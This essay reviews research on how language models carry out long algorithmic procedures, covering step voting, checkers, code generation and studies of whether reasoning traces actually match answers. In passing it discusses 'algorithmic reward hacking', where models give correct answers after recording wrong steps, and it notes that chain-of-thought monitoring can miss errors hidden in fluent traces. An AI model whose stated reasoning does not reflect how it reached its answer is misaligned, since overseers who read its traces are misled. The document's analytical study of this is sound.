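In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each step to a separate model call that received only the information it needed. They tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

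Separate calls keep old text out of the prompt, but they don't prevent new mistakes. MAKER therefore samples several replies for each step and accepts one when it leads every other by k votes. It also discards replies with warning signs such as a faulty format. If the correct reply has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the vote selects it with probability

> pᵏ / ( pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ )

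If each step is correct with probability p = 99.9%, a million-step run would have practically no chance of success without voting. Requiring the winning answer at each step to lead by three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion steps, so the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time.

By the same calculation, a lead of three votes would raise Llama's step accuracy on Dijkstra's algorithm from 83.5% to 99.2%, and its share of perfect 25-step traces from 1% to 82%. But this assumes that every step is equally hard and that errors are independent between samples. If a model is wrong more than half the time on a step, voting makes the mistake more likely, so it would probably not have helped Qwen on the few graphs where most of its BFS actions were wrong. Sinha and colleagues got only small gains from majority votes on their running sums, so the success on the Towers of Hanoi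 may not carry over to other tasks.

### Checking steps and going back

A checker can reject a wrong step before later steps use it. Suppose it catches a share c of wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and lets the model try again after each rejection. If the attempts are independent, an accepted step is correct with probability

> p / ( p + (1 − p)(1 − c) )

For Llama's Dijkstra runs, a checker that catches half of the errors would raise the share of perfect traces from 1% to only 9%. Catching 90% of errors would raise it to 61%, and catching 99% would raise it to 95%. A weak checker therefore helps little on a long trace, and reasoning models' own checks rarely find errors. The model also has to vary its replies after a step is rejected, because a model that always writes its most probable token would repeat the same step.

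When a checker notices a mistake late, the model needs to return to a state from before the mistake. *PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this. One language-model agent proposes a step, another checks the new state against a set of rules, and a third decides whether to continue, retry or go back. The system keeps a stack of earlier states so that it can return to the last valid one. It also uses reinforcement learning and a vote among several complete attempts.

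Xu and colleagues report that average accuracy rose from 26.8% to 93.8% over 86 tasks, including BFS, DFS, Dijkstra's algorithm and Floyd-Warshall. They attribute most of the gain to repeated checking, but their evidence comes from a different experiment. They removed instructions from a prompt for the N-Queens puzzle, in which no two queens on a chessboard may attack each other. Without the instruction to check each position, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 83.8% to 58.9%. They didn't remove the checking agent or the ability to go back in this experiment.

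That puzzle also involves no long trace. The prompt places all the queens except the last, so only one column is free and a model can find the answer by elimination. According to the paper's list of limitations, the evaluation covers a single constraint problem, which is hard to reconcile with results for 86 tasks. The design is sensible, but these results are weak evidence of how much checking and backtracking help on graph algorithms.

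### Writing a program instead of a trace

A model that writes code doesn't have to produce the long trace itself. It has to write a correct program once, and a computer then carries out the steps. The same program can handle a graph of five nodes or 1,000.

*Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with reasoning in text. Its method, Simple-RTC, first restates the problem without its data. The model then designs an algorithm and turns it into code, while a separate short program extracts the graph from the prompt, which also avoids copying errors. The scores below are percentages for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model.

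| Test | Reasoning in text | Simple-RTC |
|---|---|---|
| NLGraph, shortest paths | 35.9 | 100.0 |
| GraphInstruct, DFS | 89.3 | 100.0 |
| GraphArena, shortest distances, small graphs | 71.2 | 99.2 |
| GraphArena, shortest distances, large graphs | 42.6 | 99.4 |
| GraphArena, average of nine tasks, small graphs | 53.5 | 99.6 |
| GraphArena, average of nine tasks, large graphs | 16.6 | 95.4 |
| GraphWiz, Hamilton paths | 68.0 | 42.3 |
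| GraphAlgorithm, competition problems | 14.3 | 33.7 |

The gains on GraphArena are largest for large graphs, as we would expect if code removes errors that build up over many steps. The same model could evidently produce suitable algorithms but couldn't execute them reliably in text.

Hamilton paths, which visit every node exactly once, are the exception. Hu and colleagues don't explain the lower score. The task is only to decide whether such a path exists, so a model reasoning in text can guess, while a program may have to search a huge number of routes and could run out of time.

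Using code also adds a fixed overhead in time and money. On NLGraph's small problems, Simple-RTC took 24 seconds per problem and cost more than twice as much as GPT-4o reasoning in text, which took 10 seconds. On shortest-path problems with 200 nodes, Simple-RTC took 35 seconds and cost less than half as much as text reasoning, which took 208 seconds. Reusing the code for another problem of the same type reduced the time on NLGraph to 0.27 seconds.

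A program can't correct a badly chosen algorithm. Even with code, GPT-4o-mini solved only a third of the GraphAlgorithm problems, which come from programming competitions and usually require a new or adapted method. Scores rose considerably when Hu and colleagues used stronger reasoning models, o3-mini-high and DeepSeek-R1, to design the algorithms and left the rest of the process unchanged.

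## Correct answers from incorrect steps

A wrong step does not always lead to a wrong answer, as in the addition-slip run of Dijkstra's algorithm. Some researchers draw the much broader conclusion from such cases that a trace's content has little to do with the answer that follows it. Their best evidence is that models can learn to solve mazes after writing steps that belong to a different maze. But models trained on correct steps rarely write a valid trace and then a wrong answer, and irrelevant steps did not help with a task that needs long chains of arithmetic.

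### Correct answers, wrong records

Kapoor and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on BFS, DFS and Dijkstra's algorithm, using graphs of 3 to 12 nodes. The model often gave a correct final answer after recording wrong states. The accuracy of its recorded states depended on the shape of the graph. On path graphs, whose nodes form a single line, they were almost perfect at every size. On sparse random graphs they became much less accurate beyond about six nodes, while on dense graphs they often stayed accurate up to about ten, perhaps because the searches are shallower. The researchers used a single random seed and call their results exploratory.

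Some of the gap between steps and answers must come from errors that can't affect the answer, because the step score requires the entire state to be correct. Suppose a model runs BFS from A in the worked example and, when it processes C, lists C's neighbours as A and B but leaves out D. D is already in the queue because the search reached it from B, so the model still visits A, B, C, D, E in the right order even though its record of that step is wrong.

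Kapoor and colleagues call this pattern "algorithmic reward hacking". Reward hacking normally means earning a high reward during training in a way the system's designers did not intend. Gemma received no reward in this test, and its weights did not change. The name might fit if rewards in its earlier training had taught it to produce answers without following the requested steps, but an experiment on the finished model can't show whether they did. The result does support the claim that scoring only the answers overestimates how well a model carries out the procedure.

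### Mazes with correct, irrelevant or no steps

Nobody outside Google knows exactly which traces Gemma saw in training. Valmeekam and colleagues avoided this problem by training models from scratch on mazes, so they controlled every trace. They released the study in 2025 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

Each maze is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, some of them walls. The model has to write a plan, a series of moves from a start cell to a goal cell. A plan counts as correct if it reaches the goal without entering a wall, even if a shorter one exists. The traces come from A*, which keeps an open list of cells it has discovered but not yet explored. At each step it closes the cell on this list with the smallest value of

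> f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The trace has an entry for every cell that A* adds to the list or closes, with the cell's coordinates, g and h.

The models had about 380 million parameters, random initial weights and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. One learned from plans alone and one from correct traces followed by plans. The third learned from traces that had been shuffled between problems, so each maze came with its own correct plan but a search of some other maze. On new mazes of the training type, the model trained on plans alone solved 10.0%, the one trained on correct traces solved 79.9%, and the one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%. None of the swapped-trace model's traces was valid for the maze it was solving.

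The advantage also appeared on other kinds of maze. Wilson's algorithm, which generated the training mazes, leaves exactly one route between any two cells. Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search do too, though depth-first search makes longer corridors. Caves carved by a random walk and grids with randomly placed walls can contain loops and open areas. The table gives the percentage of correct plans for two groups of models. The first group trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes in the 2025 version of the study, and the second trained on 500,000 random-wall grids in the revised version.

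| Test mazes | Wilson training, plans only | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Random-wall training, correct traces | Random-wall, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 4.0 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 2.1 | 49.7 | 51.9 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first | 2.8 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| Caves | 0.0 | 2.5 | 26.0 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

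With 1,000 test mazes of each type, a difference of 1.5 points could easily be chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the differences on caves, or for the swapped model's 33-point lead on random walls, the type it was trained on. When the researchers repeated the random-wall training with different initial weights, the swapped model still led by 22 points.

Traces were valid less often on unfamiliar maze types. The model trained on correct traces of Wilson mazes produced a valid trace for 95% of its correct plans on Wilson mazes, 82% on depth-first mazes and 4% (one of 25) in caves. The random-wall model varied less, from 81% to 93% across the five maze types.

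The paper reports much lower validity for the repeat of that model, for example 43% on Wilson mazes, but those figures are probably shares of all problems rather than of correct plans. Each figure is slightly below the model's accuracy on the same mazes, and dividing it by that accuracy gives 91% to 98%.

### Valid traces and correct plans

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace's validity does not reliably predict whether the plan is correct. Yet 97.7% of the revised Wilson model's correct plans on its own type of maze had valid traces. This figure alone doesn't show that validity predicts correctness, because wrong plans might have had valid traces just as often.

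The appendix gives error counts for 5,000 replies, 1,000 for each type of maze. The validator found no error in 2,130 (42.60%) of the Wilson model's traces. About 2,086 of those traces led to correct plans, so only about 44 of the 2,829 wrong plans came from traces with no detected error. The same subtraction works for the random-wall model.

| Training mazes | Correct plans with a valid trace | Wrong plans with a valid trace |
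|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 2,086 of 2,171 (96%) | 44 of 2,829 (1.6%) |
| Random walls | 1,933 of 2,236 (86%) | 53 of 2,764 (1.9%) |

The Wilson model's plan was correct after 98% of valid traces and only 3% of invalid ones, so trace validity predicted very well whether the plan was correct.

Two features of the data make the connection look stronger than it is. First, the counts combine all five types, and the Wilson model fails on some of them in both trace and plan. Even if all 44 valid traces with wrong plans came from Wilson mazes, they would make up about 22% of the 201 wrong plans there. Second, the traces counted as invalid include some that obey every rule of A* but don't match the plan. These made up 8.24% of replies. Counting all of them as valid traces with wrong plans would raise the 1.6% to about 16%, still far below 96%.

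These numbers don't fit the claim that the trace and the plan are only loosely connected, at least for models trained on correct traces. They also don't prove that the model derives its plan from the trace, because an easy maze could make both correct independently.

### Why irrelevant steps might help

The swapped model may reach correct plans because its trace works like filler tokens, giving it room for parallel computation on the current maze while it writes about another one. This could help most with the first move of the plan, which the model can choose correctly only if it has already computed which way leads to the goal.

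Swapped traces also contain many correct examples of which grid coordinates are neighbours and how distances add up, because they are real A* searches. A network that starts with random weights has to learn this from its training data, and a plan contains far fewer examples than a trace.

An experiment with a pretrained model favours this second explanation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Wilson mazes, with A* traces in ordinary English, and obtained these percentages of correct plans:

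| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Fine-tuning on swapped traces raised Qwen3's accuracy far above its original 1.3%, which Valmeekam and colleagues take as a sign that their findings extend to pretrained models. But fine-tuning on plans alone also gave a large gain, and swapped traces did worse than plans alone on four of the five maze types. Correct traces, by contrast, raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78% with plans alone to 99%. Another maze's search apparently doesn't help a model that already understands coordinates. Comparison with the other models is difficult, though, because Qwen3-8B is about twenty times as large and, as the researchers point out, may have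 practised mazes before.

A third possibility is that traces unrelated to the maze might act as regularization, which is anything in training that stops a model from memorizing accidental details of its examples. If this were the main benefit, the swapped model's lead should shrink when each maze is repeated less often. Based on the reported batch size, the models saw each maze about 15 times when trained on 50,000 mazes and about four times when trained on 500,000. The swapped model's lead on Wilson mazes was 1.5 points with 50,000 training mazes and 3.4 points with 500,000. Both leads are small, but there is no sign of shrinking.

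These explanations concern the advantage over plans alone. The advantage over correct traces may instead arise because a model can ignore an irrelevant trace but has learned to rely on a relevant one, so mistakes in a relevant trace make the plan worse. The validator couldn't parse the trace in 36% of the revised Wilson model's replies, compared with 10% for the swapped model, which can write a familiar sort of trace whatever the maze looks like. On this account, the swapped model does better because the revised Wilson model's plans depend on the content of its traces. The two models would then reach their plans in different ways, so the success of one would be little evidence of how the other works.

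### Rewards for plans and the length of traces

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct plans improved the models but did not consistently improve their traces. The researchers started with models trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes, some with correct traces and some with swapped ones. For each maze the model wrote 16 replies, and training favoured the replies with correct plans. The table gives results on Wilson mazes before this training and at its last checkpoint.

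| Swapped traces in the training data | Correct plans, before | Correct plans, after | Valid traces among them, before | Valid traces among them, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7 | 82.5 | 84.9 | 91.9 |
| 50% | 61.8 | 87.9 | 81.2 | 73.6 |
| 75% | 60.0 | 91.2 | 30.3 | 13.2 |

In the bottom row, the share of replies with a correct plan but an invalid trace rose from 42% to 79%, while the share with a correct plan and a valid trace fell from 18% to 12%. In the top row, valid traces became more common. Rewarding correct plans seems to reinforce whichever kind of trace already accompanies them, as one would expect when the reward ignores the trace.

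Results were also mixed for models trained only on correct traces. Across all five maze types, the share of replies with no error in the trace rose from 43% to 48% for the Wilson model. For the random-wall model, it rose slightly at first and then fell from 42% to 33%, mainly because the model more often closed cells that were not on its open list.

Valmeekam and colleagues also examined whether models write longer traces for harder mazes. They conclude that trace length reflects how unfamiliar a maze is more than how much computation it needs. In one test, they gave a model trained on Wilson mazes 100 trivially easy problems in open space. It solved five and often kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. A correct search could not be that long, because A* would need only about 9,000 tokens to add and close each of the grid's 900 cells once, at five tokens per entry.

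A long trace therefore doesn't prove that a problem is hard. But the claim that length is unrelated to difficulty is too strong for familiar mazes. A valid trace has to follow A*'s operations until it reaches the goal, so it should be longer when the search is longer, and nearly all of the Wilson model's correct plans on familiar mazes had valid traces. The model produced the runaway traces on grids unlike any in its training.

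### Swapped steps in arithmetic

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the swap with grade-school mathematics and got a very different result. Two of them also worked on the maze study. They used iGSM, which generates word problems where each quantity depends on others, for example "3 more than" another quantity or the sum of several. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23, and 21 + 18 gives 16. A program can check each step of the solution against the quantities that step should use.

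The experiments used small transformers with 124 million parameters, trained on problems of up to 15 operations and tested on problems of up to 23. In addition to swapped traces, they included a version in which the tokens in the first sentences of each correct trace were shuffled. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training trace | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
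| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

The irrelevant steps did not help the swapped model, which scores 82%, compared with 88% for the model that writes no trace. Most problems in that column are short, and both models solve nearly all problems of up to five operations. The swapped model's accuracy falls to 20% at 15 operations and to about 17% beyond the training range. Always answering 0 would score about 15%, because multiplying by zero gives zero, which makes 0 a common answer.

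A trace can help the model without being valid. With 30% of sentences scrambled, no trace passed the checker, yet the model got 75% of 15-operation problems right, three times as many as without a trace. However, the checker rejects a whole trace for one unreadable passage, and most of the text in these traces was still readable and relevant. The first sentences also tend to cover the easiest quantities, since each quantity has to come after those it depends on. The model can solve 98% of five-operation problems with no trace, so it probably doesn't need a legible record of the first few steps.

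Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two tasks differ in what makes a test problem unfamiliar. A new kind of maze changes the layout within the same grid, whereas a harder arithmetic problem needs more operations in sequence. Theory supports this, because a transformer can find routes in parallel by repeated doubling, but a network of sums, differences and products can simulate any logic circuit, and no one knows a general shortcut for evaluating such circuits. The arithmetic models had only 12 layers.

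The tasks also differ in the length of their answers. A maze plan is a long series of moves, so even a model with a useless trace can work step by step while it writes the plan. An arithmetic answer is a single number, which leaves little room for this.

The amount of data may matter just as much. The arithmetic models saw about 51 million fresh problems, a hundred times the number of mazes in the larger training set. With so many examples, a model can learn the basics of the task from answers alone and gains little from a swapped trace. Training the maze models on tens of millions of mazes would test this. If the plans-only model caught up with the model trained on swapped traces, scarce data would probably explain why those traces had helped.

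### How wrong steps reach right answers

Even the model trained only on correct arithmetic traces wrote invalid ones more often as problems became longer. Among its correct answers, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, 68% of correct answers had a valid trace, compared with 6% of wrong ones, so trace validity and answer correctness were still related, but less strongly than on shorter problems.

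The researchers traced how these answers survived. Of the 750 invalid traces with correct answers at 23 operations, 352 did not parse, often a matter of an undefined symbol. Another 377 used a wrong quantity somewhere:

- in 234, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one, or the step gave the same result;
- in 119, the step gave a wrong value, but a later step multiplied it by zero;
- in 20, the wrong value fed into the answer, which came out right anyway;
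- in 4, no later step used the wrong value.

Such coincidences happen easily with only 23 possible values and many zeros. Multiplying by zero erases an error here, just as taking the smaller distance in Dijkstra's algorithm erased the addition slip. The written calculation leads to the right number even with the mistake, so errors of this kind don't suggest that the model found its answer by some hidden method.

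The opposite case, a wrong answer from a trace marked valid, occurs mostly because the checker tests whether each step uses the right quantities but not whether it combines them correctly. Of the 132 such traces at 20 operations, 124 used the right numbers but multiplied the wrong pairs.

About half of the invalid traces behind correct answers at 23 operations had sound syntax and arithmetic, so a reader could find the error only by comparing the trace with the problem. Developers who read chains of thought to look for misbehaviour face the same difficulty, which arose in this experiment even though the model had no reason to conceal anything. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that reliability on familiar tasks may not carry over to harder ones, but they do not conclude that such monitoring is useless.

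### Searches inside the model

A valid trace could also fail to describe the computation that produced the answer. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked for classic search algorithms inside Llama-3.1-8B. They described rooms connected as a small tree and asked about a route from the lobby to a goal room. The model had to reply "yes" or "no" in a single token, so any search had to happen inside its 32 layers.

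For each layer, the researchers took the two rooms whose internal vectors were most similar and treated that pair as one step of a search. They then compared the sequence of pairs with every possible run of BFS and DFS on the tree. On average, only 18% of the steps matched BFS in the right order, and 24% matched DFS. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama gave similar results.

The attention patterns suggested a more gradual process. The final token gave significantly more attention to rooms on the correct route in 14 of the 32 layers, and to the wrong route in only three. Eberle and colleagues infer that the model shifts its attention towards the goal instead of searching exhaustively. Their conference abstract, *How do LLMs Solve Multi-step Reasoning?*, adds that the results don't support the idea that the model relies on an accurate map.

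This evidence against a search is limited. The method allows only one pair of rooms per layer, so it would miss a search that extends many routes at once, as the small transformers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* did. The most similar pair of vectors also may not be the pair the model is working on. A match of 18% or 24% is hard to judge without knowing how closely a random sequence of pairs would match.

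The experiment also involved no written steps. If Llama had answered "yes" and then printed a perfect BFS on request, the search would have explained an answer it had already given. A search written before the answer can be part of the computation that produces it.

### What a reader can infer from a trace

A reader who checks every step of a Dijkstra trace against the edge list can confirm that the distances are right, even if the model computed them some other way. The trace's appearance is poor evidence of whether the model used the steps it wrote.

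Earlier researchers found that models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities a question needs, and took this as a sign of planning. In the arithmetic study, Puduppully and colleagues instead trained a model on traces that computed every quantity. At 15 operations, the share of traces without unneeded quantities fell from 99.9% to 40%. When they kept a problem's text but asked about a different quantity, the model trained on minimal traces sometimes continued towards the original one. At 20 operations, this raised the share of correct answers with superfluous steps from 0.4% to 3.7%. The traces were minimal largely because of the training texts and the way the questions were posed.

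Deleting part of a trace is a more direct test, but its results are easy to misread. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that models performed almost as well after researchers removed half of the reasoning. One of those researchers, Weiyan Shi, warned that the reasoning may not be linked to the final output. Another possible explanation is that the reasoning is repetitive, as in a Dijkstra trace that records the complete state in every row, where the model needs only the latest row.

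Changing a value is more informative than deleting one. Suppose a model running the worked example has just written the row after C, with B at 3, and a tester changes the 3 to a 2. If the model then gives 7 for D and 10 for E, it is using the written row. If it gives 8 and 11, it has ignored the change and must have obtained the distances another way, perhaps by recomputing them from the edges. Sinha and colleagues ran a similar test by planting wrong totals in running sums. The wrong totals affected some models but not others, so even on the same task, models differ in how much their answers depend on the preceding text.
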